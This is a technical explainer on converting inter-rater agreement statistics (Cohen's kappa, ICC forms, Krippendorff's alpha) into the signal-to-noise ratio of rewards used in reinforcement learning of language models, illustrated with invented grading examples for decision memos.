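# Converting kappa, ICC and Krippendorff's alpha into the signal-to-noise ratio of a reward

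## What does agreement between raters say about noise in a reward?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a response, a grader gives it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. A program can check an arithmetic answer but can't grade a legal summary or a piece of advice, so developers use people or another AI system for those. These graders disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier grades, so part of every reward they give is noise that depends on who graded the response and when.

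To estimate the noise in a reward, developers usually have several raters grade the same responses and then compute an agreement statistic, most often Cohen's kappa, the intraclass correlation (ICC) or Krippendorff's alpha. Some papers use agreement to support claims about training. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), which compares AI judges that check citations, states, "Low inter-judge agreement signals high reward noise". *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports running one judge ten times on each of ten fixed responses and finding that the verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time. It concludes from this high agreement that the judge's randomness was too small to explain the difference between two training methods. Either inference may be sound, but developers need to know how large the real differences between responses are compared with the errors,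 and an agreement figure does not give that directly.

### From grades to a reward

Many graders work from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a formula in which the reward is a weighted sum of the grader's scores on each criterion. The training demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026) is typical, with 402 prompts and an average of 7.44 yes/no criteria per prompt. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding up the scores loses information, because two responses that satisfy quite different criteria can get the same reward.

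A reward model can also be trained on comparisons. For general requests, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, had a language model compare each pair of answers four times, in random order. It averaged the four judgments, dropped pairs whose answers were judged too close, and trained a separate reward model on the remaining 66,000 pairs. The reward model then scored new answers by itself.

The running example is an AI system that writes memos recommending a decision, such as whether a hospital should change its supplier. Reviewers use a rubric to check whether each memo sets out the real alternatives, gives evidence that supports its recommendation, and addresses the main risk. They give the memo a score from 0 to 10 or, in some versions of the example, only a pass or a fail, and this grade becomes the reward. All the numbers for the memos are invented.

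Training rarely uses such a grade in its raw form. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm asks only how each one did against the others. The result is the group-relative advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. The group had 64 responses in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* and 8 in *Autorubric*. Some versions don't divide by the standard deviation; *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions one, Dr. GRPO, that removes this step to reduce bias.

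Suppose four memos on the supplier question score 8, 6, 5 and 5. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.22, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training pushes the model towards the first memo and away from the last two. If a reviewer marks every memo two points lower, the advantages stay the same, because subtracting the mean removes the shift. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) relies on this property in its short-story experiment, where the cheap grader has to match an expert on advantage but its absolute scores may be off. An error on a single memo, however, changes the advantages. If the reviewer gives the first memo a 6 by mistake, they become 1, 1, −1 and −1, and training now pushes the model towards the second memo as strongly as towards the first.

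### True score, error and reliability

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams, splits every observed score in two:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average score a response would get over all the raters and occasions that the scoring is meant to represent. Error is the difference between the score it received and that average. Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, warn against confusing the true score with "Platonic Truth", since any bias shared by all the observations is also part of their average. If every reviewer favors confident prose, confident memos have higher true scores, whether or not they give better advice.

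For any one response the errors average to zero by construction, so across responses they do not rise or fall with the true scores. The two variances then simply add:

variance of observed scores = variance of true scores + variance of errors

Reliability, written rho, is the share of observed variance that comes from true scores. If the true scores of a set of memos have a variance of 4 and the errors have a variance of 1, the observed variance is 5 and rho is 4/5, or 0.8. A trainer can also use rho to adjust a single grade toward the mean. Revelle and Condon give the best estimate of a true score as the overall mean plus rho times the observed score's distance from that mean. If the mean is 5, a memo that scores 10 has an estimated true score of 9 when rho is 0.8, but only 6 when rho is 0.2.

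Nobody observes true scores, so rho has to be estimated indirectly, from the agreement between reviewers. Briggs's *A Guide to Reliability* makes the argument for two parallel forms of a test, and it also applies to two reviewers. Each reviewer's score is the memo's true score plus that reviewer's own error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, the covariance of the two sets of scores equals the true-score variance, because only the true score makes them move together. If the two sets also have the same variance, dividing the covariance by that variance gives their correlation, which is rho. This result depends on the errors being unrelated. If two reviewers overrate the same memos for the same bad reason, the calculation counts their shared error as signal.

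The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the two parts with each other instead of comparing one with the total. True-score variance is rho times the observed variance, and error variance is (1 − rho) times the observed variance. Divide the first by the second and the observed variance cancels:

SNR = rho / (1 − rho)

Revelle and Condon credit this way of putting it to the psychometricians Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who wrote about it in 1964. Brennan (2003) also credits them, in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*.

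| Reliability (rho) | Error's share of the variance | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |

The SNR rises faster as reliability increases. Raising reliability from 0.2 to 0.5 adds less than one unit of SNR, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five. Brennan illustrates this with test items, each of which is one more reading of the same person. A tester needs 22% more items to raise reliability from 0.50 to 0.55, and 111% more to raise it from 0.90 to 0.95. The SNR rises by exactly those percentages. This also makes high reliabilities hard to convert precisely. If a coefficient of 0.90 could just as well be 0.85 or 0.95, the SNR could be anywhere between 5.7 and 19.

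These are ratios of variances, which are squared. At a rho of 0.8, the signal has four times the variance of the noise, but the typical error is still half the size of the typical true difference between memos.

AI judges are not always that reliable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports ICCs of 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini, two small OpenAI models that scored the same answers 50 times. Treating those coefficients as rho gives SNRs of about 1.4 and 3.4.

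### The three agreement statistics

Kappa is for categories, such as pass and fail. It credits raters only with the agreement they achieve beyond chance, as a share of the most they could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each kept their own mix of verdicts but assigned them without looking at the responses.

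The ICC is for numerical scores. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* sets out its simplest version, in which a score is a grand mean plus an effect of the thing scored plus an error:

ICC = variance between responses / (variance between responses + error variance)

This is rho in so many words, though the ICC comes in several forms that count different things as error.

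Krippendorff's alpha takes any number of raters and any kind of scale, and it tolerates gaps where a rater skipped a response. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, builds it from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared distance between scores that different raters gave to the same response. D_e is the average squared distance expected if scores were assigned to responses at random. The user chooses how to measure distance. For one small data set with four raters, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.743 when all mismatches count equally and 0.849 when larger gaps count more.

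In a smaller example of Krippendorff's, two observers, Meg and Owen, sort ten items into 0s and 1s and match on six. Meg uses the 1 twice and Owen four times, and at those rates they would match 56% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.56) / 0.44, or 0.09. Alpha is 0.095. The ICC, with the verdicts treated as numbers, is 0.10, from a variance of about 0.022 between items and 0.2 for error. Ten items give only a crude estimate, but if it is right, the noise in a single verdict has nine times the variance of the signal.

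### Good memos, bad memos and wrong verdicts

None of these statistics requires knowing which memos are actually good. When there is an outside standard, such as the judgment of a panel of experts with plenty of time, we can count a reviewer's mistakes directly.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 memos are truly good, so the base rate p is 0.6. A reviewer fails 60 of the good memos, a false negative rate of 0.1, and passes 80 of the 400 bad ones, a false positive rate of 0.2. The share the reviewer passes, q, is (540 + 80) / 1,000, or 0.62. Although 140 verdicts are wrong, q is close to p because the 60 false negatives and 80 false positives nearly cancel.

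Youden's index, J, puts the two error rates into one number:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

For this reviewer J is 0.7, which is also the gap between the pass rates of good memos (0.9) and bad ones (0.2). If a pass gets a reward of 1 and a fail gets 0, a good memo therefore gets 0.7 more than a bad one on average. J is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who passes everything, even though the latter never fails a good memo.

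J depends only on the two error rates, while kappa also depends on the base rate and can drop sharply when one verdict is rare. Reviewers can also agree closely and still have a low J. If they all pass the confident memos and fail the hesitant ones, they agree perfectly, but how often they are right depends on how well confidence tracks good advice.

### Why the conversion is not automatic

Converting rho to SNR takes one line of algebra. But rho depends on both the raters and the responses used to measure it, and a training run has its own raters and responses.

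Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, separates the absolute size of measurement error from the relative measure that reliability coefficients express. The same error gives a lower coefficient in a more uniform group of people or responses, so the same test can look less reliable among university students than among everyone of their age. *We need to talk about reliability* describes the extreme case, in which even a very accurate instrument cannot tell apart people whose scores are almost identical.

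Training tends to produce that kind of uniformity. Suppose the memo reviewers showed a rho of 0.8 on a varied sample, with a true-score variance of 4 and an error variance of 1. After some weeks of training, the memos are more alike and their true-score variance is down to 1. The reviewers are as careful as before, so the error variance is still 1, but rho has fallen to 0.5 and the SNR has fallen from 4 to 1. In the *Autorubric* run, the number of validation responses with a perfect rubric score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and the scores can't show which of two perfect-scoring responses is better.

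A trainer can partly correct for this by taking the error variance from the agreement study, measuring the variance of the rewards in the run itself, and computing rho as 1 − (error variance / reward variance). This helps because error variance usually changes less than rho from one set of outputs to another. For the later memos, rho is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The calculation assumes that the new memos are no harder to grade than the old ones, which is far from certain. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise a model that has changed during training.

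The conversion also depends on which differences between responses went into the coefficient. *The Coin Flip Judge?* attributes 55.3% of the variance in its judges' scores to differences between questions, which it calls genuine quality, and the other 44.7% to noise, which implies an SNR of 1.2. But GRPO compares answers to the same question, and subtracting the group mean removes whatever raises or lowers all their scores together.

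The choice of raters matters just as much. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.627 between two AI judges and an ICC of 0.977 for one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, over three runs on the same material. The formula converts these to SNRs of about 1.7 and 42. The two SNRs differ because the alpha counts differences between judges as error, while the ICC reflects only one judge's randomness, which is small at a temperature of 0, the setting that makes a model's output least variable.

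For a run that uses one judge throughout, the 42 is right in one sense, because that judge will give nearly the same reward each time. But if the scores are meant to represent competent judges in general, that judge's peculiarities are errors too. Rerunning the judge won't average them away, and the model in training can learn them. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model separately with each of five AI judges, and the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in the final scores.

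## How do ICC, Krippendorff's alpha and weighted kappa convert into a signal-to-noise ratio?

With numerical scores, the conversion starts from a table that has a row for each response and a column for each rater. Suppose four reviewers each grade the same 100 memos. A score then depends on how highly reviewers in general rate the memo, how strict this reviewer is, and a remainder:

score = overall mean + memo effect + reviewer effect + residual

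The residual combines a reviewer's reaction to a particular memo with the reviewer's inconsistency, and the two can't be separated when each reviewer grades each memo only once. Each effect has its own variance, called a variance component. Let the components be 0.50 for memos, 0.15 for reviewers and 0.35 for the residual.

An analysis of variance estimates these components from mean squares, which are sums of squared deviations divided by the number of deviations that are free to vary. For the memos, the analyst averages each memo's four grades, sums the squared distances of these averages from the overall mean, multiplies by four (each average represents four grades) and divides by 99. The result overstates the differences between memos, because residuals don't fully cancel in an average of four. The reviewers' strictness doesn't affect it, because the same four people graded every memo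 and shifted every average equally.

| Mean square | Expected value | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Between memos | 4 × memo variance + residual variance | 2.35 |
| Between reviewers | 100 × reviewer variance + residual variance | 15.35 |
| Residual | residual variance | 0.35 |

The memo variance is then (2.35 − 0.35) / 4 = 0.50, and the reviewer variance is (15.35 − 0.35) / 100 = 0.15.

The memo variance is the signal. If differences in reviewers' strictness count as error, the ICC measures absolute agreement. It is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.15 + 0.35) = 0.50, and the SNR is 1.0. If they don't count, the ICC measures consistency, which is whether reviewers see the same differences between memos regardless of how strict they are. It is then 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.35) ≈ 0.59, and the SNR is about 1.4.

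### Six ICCs from one set of scores

Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, set out six forms of the ICC, and papers still use their labels. The first number gives the design. In ICC(1,1), each response has its own set of raters, so the analyst can run only a one-way analysis, which cannot separate differences in rater strictness from residual error. ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1) come from a two-way analysis of raters who all scored the same responses. ICC(2,1) measures agreement and treats the raters as a sample from a larger pool, while ICC(3,1) measures consistency among these particular raters. The second number is how many raters' scores go into the average that the coefficient describes.

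Shrout and Fleiss applied all six forms of the ICC to the same 24 ratings, from four judges who each scored the same six targets. The mean squares were 11.24 between targets, 32.49 between judges and 1.02 for the residual. The variance in the judges' strictness was therefore about 5.2, twice the variance between targets.

| Form | What it describes | ICC | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) | One rater, one-way analysis | 0.17 | 0.2 |
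| ICC(2,1) | One rater, agreement | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| ICC(3,1) | One rater, consistency | 0.71 | 2.5 |
| ICC(1,4) | Mean of four, one-way analysis | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| ICC(2,4) | Mean of four, agreement | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| ICC(3,4) | Mean of four, consistency | 0.91 | 10 |

The largest SNR is fifty times the smallest, so an ICC can't be converted unless the paper reports which form it is. Shrout and Fleiss complained in 1979 that researchers often didn't say which form they had used.

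The 0.17 is also mistaken because it comes from a one-way analysis, even though these judges all scored the same targets. On such data, a one-way analysis gives too low a figure on average, because differences in the judges' strictness enter the error term but not the mean square between targets. The effect is smaller when strictness varies less. For the 100 memos, ICC(1,1) is 0.48 instead of 0.50.

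### Agreement or consistency?

For a group-relative advantage, the choice depends on who grades the responses within a group. If one reviewer grades all eight memos on a prompt, subtracting the group mean removes the effect of that reviewer's strictness, so the error variance is 0.35 and the SNR is 1.4. If different reviewers grade the eight memos, a memo can score below the group mean because its reviewer was strict. The error variance is then 0.50 and the SNR is 1.0. A trainer could therefore raise the SNR by 40% by assigning all the memos on a prompt to one reviewer.

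Shrout and Fleiss make the same distinction for research studies. When each judge rates a separate sample and the researcher pools all the data, differences in strictness add to the noise, so ICC(2,1) applies. When the researcher analyses each judge's ratings separately and pools only the results, those differences don't add noise, so ICC(3,1) applies. Shrout and Fleiss reject the statistician John Bartko's claim that consistency is never an appropriate measure of rater reliability. Their counterexample is a correlation study in which one judge does all the ratings, so the judge's general level has no effect on the correlations. A reviewer who grades a whole group is in much the same position.

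Bartko's view fits better if any part of the training pipeline uses absolute scores. For instance, a trainer who discards every memo scored below 5 will discard more memos under a strict reviewer, even if that reviewer ranks them perfectly.

### Averaging multiplies the SNR

A trainer can also have several reviewers grade each memo and use the mean as the reward. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a mean of k scores from the reliability of one:

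rho_k = k × rho / (1 + (k − 1) × rho)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the share of error that remains, (1 − rho) / (1 + (k − 1) × rho). Dividing the reliability by the share of error cancels the denominators and leaves

SNR_k = k × rho / (1 − rho) = k × SNR

Averaging the scores of k reviewers leaves a memo's true score unchanged and divides the error variance by k, so it multiplies the SNR by k. In the memo example, the consistency ICC for one reviewer gives an SNR of 1.43 (rounded to 1.4 earlier). Four reviewers give 5.7, which corresponds to an ICC of 0.85. If each memo gets its own four reviewers, differences in strictness also average out, and the SNR rises from 1.0 to 4.0. These gains require independent errors, because averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all four reviewers make.

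The rule makes it easy to plan the number of raters. Shrout and Fleiss advise starting from the lower confidence limit of the single-rater ICC rather than the estimate. If that limit is 0.40, the single-rater SNR may be as low as 0.67. A reliability of 0.80 is an SNR of 4, so reaching it would then take 4 / 0.67, or six raters.

The more common error is to treat the reliability of a mean rating as the reliability of a single rating. Suppose a pilot study reports an ICC of 0.85 for the mean of four reviewers, but the training run uses one reviewer per memo. The trainer expects an SNR of 5.7 and gets 1.4. Shrout and Fleiss found a similar error in a 1972 study of interpersonal warmth, in which 30 observers rated 15 people. The study correctly reported a reliability of 0.90 for the mean rating, but then generalized to single observers, whose reliability was below 0.30. The SNR of the mean was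 9, so a single observer's was about 0.3.

When the same panel will grade everything, its members' particular reactions to a memo are part of what the panel's mean is supposed to capture, and only the members' inconsistency is noise. ICC(3,k) can't separate the two because its residual contains both. Shrout and Fleiss therefore recommend the formula only where such reactions are absent. Where they are present, it understates the reliability of that panel's mean. It also doesn't measure how well the panel represents reviewers in general.

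### Krippendorff's alpha is nearly a one-way ICC

Alpha looks quite different from an ICC because its formula has no variances in it, only distances between pairs of scores. But the average squared distance between two scores drawn at random is twice their variance. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, uses this fact to derive alpha from the one-way analysis. The observed disagreement, D_o, is twice the error variance, and the expected disagreement, D_e, is twice the total variance. The twos cancel:

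alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e = 1 − error variance / total variance

Krippendorff's alpha with squared distances is the ICC for a single rater, counting differences in strictness between raters as error. The SNR of one rater's score is therefore alpha / (1 − alpha). If the reward is the mean of k raters' scores, its SNR is k times as large.

The match is not exact in small samples. Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, traces the difference to the estimate of total variance. Alpha takes this from all the scores together, as if they were independent, although several of them belong to the same response. The estimate comes out too low, and so does alpha. When every response has k scores and there are N scores in all, the algebra of the mean squares gives an exact relation:

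SNR from alpha = SNR from the one-way ICC × (N − k) / (N − 1)

This explains the small gap between the ICC and alpha for Meg and Owen's 20 scores. The ICC of 0.10 gives an SNR of 0.111, and multiplying by 18/19 gives 0.105, the SNR for their alpha of 0.095. For the 100 memos, the factor is 396/399, and alpha is 0.479 against a one-way ICC of 0.480. The SNR from alpha is 5% lower than the SNR from the ICC with 16 responses and four raters, and 24% lower with four responses and 16 raters.

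The total error can be larger, because the ICC is itself biased downward in small samples. In Hughes's simulations with 64 scores per data set, alpha fell short of the true coefficient by up to nearly 10% with 16 responses and four raters, about 15% with eight of each, and about 30% with four responses and 16 raters. A trainer with a fixed number of grades for an agreement study is therefore better off grading more responses before adding raters.

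The confidence intervals need more caution than the estimates. In the 2021 article, Hughes recommended an interval computed by resampling the responses while holding the expected disagreement fixed, and reported that it worked well. The 2022 simulations showed that such intervals are far too narrow once alpha is fairly high, which is also where the SNR is most sensitive to changes in alpha. Hughes proposes a jackknife instead, which recomputes the estimate with one response left out at a time.

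### Weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa penalizes ratings of 7 and 8 as much as ratings of 7 and 1. Weighted kappa penalizes each mismatch by the number of steps between the two categories if the weights are linear, or by the square of that number if they are quadratic.

Joseph Fleiss and Jacob Cohen showed in 1973 that quadratically weighted kappa is, in effect, an ICC, provided the ICC counts systematic differences between raters as part of the variability (quoted in Xie, Gadepalli and Cheetham, 2017, *Reformulation and Generalisation of the Cohen and Fleiss Kappas*). This is the agreement form of the ICC. *Corrected Zegers-ten Berge Coefficients Are Special Cases of Cohen's Weighted Kappa* (Warrens, 2014) gives the formula for kappa in mean squares, which differs from ICC(2,1) only in a term that matters for small samples. For the 100 memos, quadratic kappa is 0.497 and ICC(2,1) is 0.500. Warrens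 also says that ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1) are equal in large samples, which is true only if the raters have the same mean. The memo reviewers have different means, so their ICC(2,1) stays at 0.50 and their ICC(3,1) at 0.59 however many memos they grade.

The case of two raters shows where the coefficients part. Let v1 and v2 be the variances of their scores, c the covariance, and d the difference between their means. Leaving out a small-sample correction to d², the formulas that de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, compare are:

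quadratic kappa = 2c / (v1 + v2 + d²)

ICC(3,1) = 2c / (v1 + v2)

Pearson correlation = c / √(v1 × v2)

A difference in strictness between raters lowers only quadratic kappa. If some raters spread their scores more widely than others, quadratic kappa and the ICC both fall, but the Pearson correlation doesn't. When one reviewer grades each whole group, GRPO removes differences in strictness, and dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes differences in spread, so the Pearson correlation may be the closest match to the signal that reaches the model.

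In an example from De Raadt and colleagues, two observers rated one teacher on 35 items, each on a four-point scale. The observers disagreed on 23% of the items, always by one point, and the first observer gave the more generous rating each time.

| Coefficient | Value | Value / (1 − value) |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted kappa | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| Linearly weighted kappa | 0.68 | 2.1 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.77 | 3.3 |
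| ICC(3,1) | 0.81 | 4.3 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.83 | 4.9 |

Only the last three rows are signal-to-noise ratios. De Raadt and colleagues conclude from their own data that the choice between quadratic kappa and one of the correlations hardly matters, since nearly all led to the same verdict on whether the ratings were reliable. That is reasonable for judging reliability, but the choice matters more for an SNR, because raising a coefficient from 0.77 to 0.83 increases the ratio by almost half.

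Similar results hold for unweighted kappa when there are only two categories. All disagreements are then the same size, so every weighting, including the quadratic one, gives the same kappa. *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* (Blackman and Koval, 1993) shows that four kappa-type coefficients, including Cohen's, are ICCs for different analysis-of-variance designs, and that under one standard model they become equivalent in large samples. Pass/fail grades also raise their own problems, starting with how to define the "true score" of a yes/no verdict.

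### When the two raters are an AI judge and a human

Developers now use these coefficients to decide whether an AI judge can replace a human rater. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ICC, Krippendorff's alpha and two rank correlations between judges and humans from a limited number of human annotations. The method picks texts for humans to annotate on which the judge's agreement with other AI models is similar to its agreement with them on the full set. This cut the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with picking texts at random.

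A coefficient between a judge and a human reflects the errors of both, so even a perfect estimate of it is not the judge's reliability. The formulas so far assume that the raters have about the same error variance. Suppose the true scores have a variance of 1, the judge's errors also have a variance of 1, and the human score is the mean of a careful panel with an error variance of only 0.1. The covariance is 1 and the two observed variances are 2 and 1.1, so the ICC is 2 / 3.1, or 0.65. That converts to an SNR of 1.8, although the judge's own SNR is 1 and the panel's is 10.

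If the errors are independent and both score the same quality on the same scale, the trainer can get the judge's SNR from the same data:

judge's SNR = covariance / (judge's variance − covariance)

Here that is 1 / (2 − 1), or 1. The calculation needs the raw scores, or at least the variances and the covariance, and papers that report only the coefficient don't supply them.

### Why other distances don't convert

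When two independent sources of variation combine, their average squared distances add up, which lets alpha or quadratic kappa split the total into signal and noise. Other distances, such as absolute distances, don't add up this way, so one minus the ratio of their averages is not the signal's share of the total.

When scores follow a normal distribution, the average absolute distance between them is proportional to the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. If raters also don't differ in strictness, a linearly weighted coefficient is therefore about 1 − √(1 − rho), where rho is the true reliability. A true reliability of 0.50 appears as 0.29, and 0.80 appears as 0.55. Putting 0.55 into the SNR formula gives 1.2 instead of 4. Hughes calls the use of absolute distances in alpha "disastrous" because the estimate is much too low.

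Running that formula backwards to get a reliability from a published linear kappa doesn't work on coarse scales. For the teacher's ratings, it would turn the linear kappa of 0.68 into a reliability of 0.90, but the quadratic kappa for the same ratings is 0.77.

With nominal distances, which count every mismatch as 1, alpha can be 0 even when the scores contain signal. Suppose one reviewer gives four memos 2, 5, 6 and 9, and another gives them 3, 4, 7 and 8. They never give the same memo the same score, so nominal alpha is 0. With squared distances, alpha is 0.92 and the SNR is 11. Squared distances are the right choice for a numerical reward, because the two reviewers' scores would push training in nearly the same direction.

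Ordinal alpha is harder to interpret, partly because the name covers more than one calculation. Krippendorff's ordinal distance depends on how many scores in the data lie between two values, so a step from 5 to 6 counts for more if many memos scored 5 or 6. The result describes noise in something like ranks, but the training algorithm receives the scores themselves. The table of distances in Hughes's 2021 article also lists the squared difference as an option for ordinal data, which makes ordinal alpha the same as interval alpha. For Krippendorff's data set with four raters, alpha is 0.849 with squared distances, and the online chapter *Krippendorff's Alpha* gets 0.815 with ordinal distances and 0.797 with ratio distances. The formula would convert these values into signal-to-noise ratios of 5.6, 4.4 and 3.9.

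Anyone who has the raw scores can avoid the problem by recomputing alpha with squared distances between the rewards instead of the category numbers. Suppose a rubric has the grades "poor", "fair" and "good", and training turns them into rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. Confusing poor with fair then counts sixteen times as much as confusing fair with good, whereas quadratic weights on the categories 1, 2 and 3 would count the two mistakes equally.

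### An alpha of 0.44 and an ICC of 0.89

Two of these coefficients can differ widely on the same ratings. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (Kim, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDaS, an AI system that analyses fitness-tracker data and reports possible signs of disease. Experts scored reports from CoDaS and rival systems on seven qualities, from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had written which. Krippendorff's alpha with ordinal distances was 0.443, which the paper calls low-to-moderate agreement, while the ICC was 0.888, which it calls excellent. The formula converts these to signal-to-noise ratios of about 0.8 and 7.9.

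Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to calibration. They say the experts used the scale differently, which lowers alpha, but agreed on which systems were better, which a consistency ICC measures. Calibration must explain part of the gap, but their ICC is ICC(3,k), the reliability of the mean of all the raters, whereas alpha describes one rater. Averaging over ten raters would produce a tenfold difference in SNR even if every expert used the scale identically. The ordinal distances also affect the gap, but we can't tell in which direction without the ratings.

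The study doesn't give the number of raters behind the 0.888, or the single-rater ICC, so the gap can't be divided up exactly. It does give both for a second panel, in which 12 clinicians rated 17 possible biomarkers. Four of their seven rating scales are enough to show the pattern:

| Scale | Alpha | ICC(3,1) | ICC(3,12) | SNR, one clinician | SNR, mean of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurability | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.7 | 20 |
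| Effect-size meaningfulness | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 1.0 | 12 |
| Validity | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.9 | 11 |
| Confidence to act | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.6 | 7 |

The single-rater SNRs come from ICC(3,1), and averaging multiplies them by 12. Using ICC(3,1) instead of alpha removes differences in calibration and also changes the distance function, which together raise the SNR by roughly 10% to 50% across the seven scales. Most of the gap therefore comes from averaging, though Kim and colleagues again attribute it to how the clinicians used the scale. If the first panel was similar, averaging seven to nine raters would account for the part of its gap that calibration doesn't explain.

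Kim and colleagues analyze the mean of the 12 clinicians' ratings, so the high ICCs are the right ones for their purpose. A trainer who hired one such clinician to grade each response would have an SNR between 0.6 and 1.7. The first panel's figures are an even less certain guide to the SNR in training, because the systems it compared had very different mean overall scores (3.74, 2.12 and 1.63). Scores for reports from a single system in training would probably be much closer together.

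## How does kappa on pass/fail verdicts or pairwise preferences convert?

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, a memo that 70% of all competent reviewers would pass has a true score of 0.7, though no single reviewer can give it that score. *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability* (Kraemer, 1979) bases its model of kappa on this idea, with each response having some probability that a randomly drawn rater will pass it.

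Kappa is a reliability in this model. Call a response's pass probability t. Two raters agree on the response if both pass it or both fail it, which happens with probability t² + (1 − t)². The average of t over all responses is q, the share marked as passing, so the average agreement works out as 1 − 2q(1 − q) + 2 × (variance of t). Chance agreement is q² + (1 − q)², which equals 1 − 2q(1 − q). Raters therefore beat chance by twice the variance of t, and the most they could beat it by is 2q(1 − q). Dividing one by the other gives

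kappa = variance of t / (q(1 − q))

The denominator is the total variance of a 0/1 verdict, so kappa is rho for a pass/fail reward. The SNR is therefore kappa / (1 − kappa).

Suppose a third of the memos would pass with 90% of reviewers, a third with 60% and a third with 30%. Then q is 0.6, the variance of t is 0.06 and the total variance is 0.24, so kappa is 0.25 and the SNR is 0.33. Memos that pass have an average t of 0.70, and memos that fail have an average t of 0.45. The difference, 0.25, equals kappa, and Kraemer shows that this is always true. If three independent reviewers judge each memo and the reward is the share who pass it, the SNR triples to 1.0, just as it does for numerical scores.

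Yazdani and colleagues collected three verdicts on each of a sample of rubric criteria. On one set of medical prompts, pairs of verdicts agreed 94.6% of the time and kappa was 0.883, which converts to an SNR of 7.5. On a set of science prompts, pairs agreed 95.0% of the time, but kappa was 0.862, which converts to an SNR of 6.2. The science SNR is lower despite the higher agreement because more of the science verdicts are passes (about 76% against 64%, working back from the published figures), so they vary less. The verdicts are repeated judgments, so the noise in both SNRs includes only the randomness of the judging.

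### When responses really are good or bad

Kraemer's general result holds however the pass probabilities are distributed. In the simplest special case, every response is truly good or truly bad, and the pass rates of the two groups differ by Youden's J. A quantity that takes one value for a share p of cases and a value J lower for the rest has a variance of p(1 − p)J². Therefore

kappa = p(1 − p)J² / (q(1 − q))

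For the reviewer who failed 10% of the good memos and passed 20% of the bad ones, p was 0.6, J was 0.7 and q was 0.62. Two such reviewers would have a kappa of 0.1176 / 0.2356, or 0.50, which gives an SNR of 1.0. Half the variance in the reward would then be noise, even though each reviewer gets 86% of verdicts right.

In Kraemer's example, a medical test is right for 95% of the people who have a condition and 95% of those who don't, so J is 0.9. Only 5% of people have the condition. The test is positive for 9.5% of people, and half of those results are false. Kappa is 0.0475 × 0.81 / 0.0860, or 0.448, which is an SNR of 0.81. If half the people had the condition, the same test would have a kappa of 0.81 and an SNR of 4.3. Statisticians dispute whether it is a flaw that kappa drops when the condition is rare, but the signal's share of the variance does fall. Kraemer remarks that it is hard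 to name a medical test with lower error rates, so a kappa that looks poor by the usual standards may be close to the best available.

The formula also implies that a kappa between a judge and the truth should be squared before it is converted to an SNR, provided the judge passes about the right share of responses. If each response is either truly good or truly bad, the kappa between two equally accurate, independent graders is already the square of the correlation between one grader's verdict and the truth. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents on professional tasks, reports a kappa of 0.911 between its automated grader and human experts, who agreed with each other on 99.8% of criteria. The grader and the experts passed almost the same share of criteria, so if the experts' verdicts are nearly the truth, 0.911 is close to the grader's correlation with the truth. Squaring it gives a reliability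 of 0.83 and an SNR of 4.9. Converting 0.911 without squaring it would overstate the SNR as 10.

### What kappa and the pass rate leave open

Kappa and the pass rate are not enough to work out the error rates, because they give two equations for three unknowns, the base rate p and the two error rates. The pass rate q gives the equation q = false positive rate + J × p, which *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) draws as a straight line with slope J. Kappa gives the other. The four reviewers in this table have different values for the unknowns, but they all pass 62% of memos, agree with a colleague of the same kind 76% of the time and have a kappa of 0.50.

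| Share truly good | False positive rate | False negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 31% | 0% | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 20% | 10% | 0.70 |
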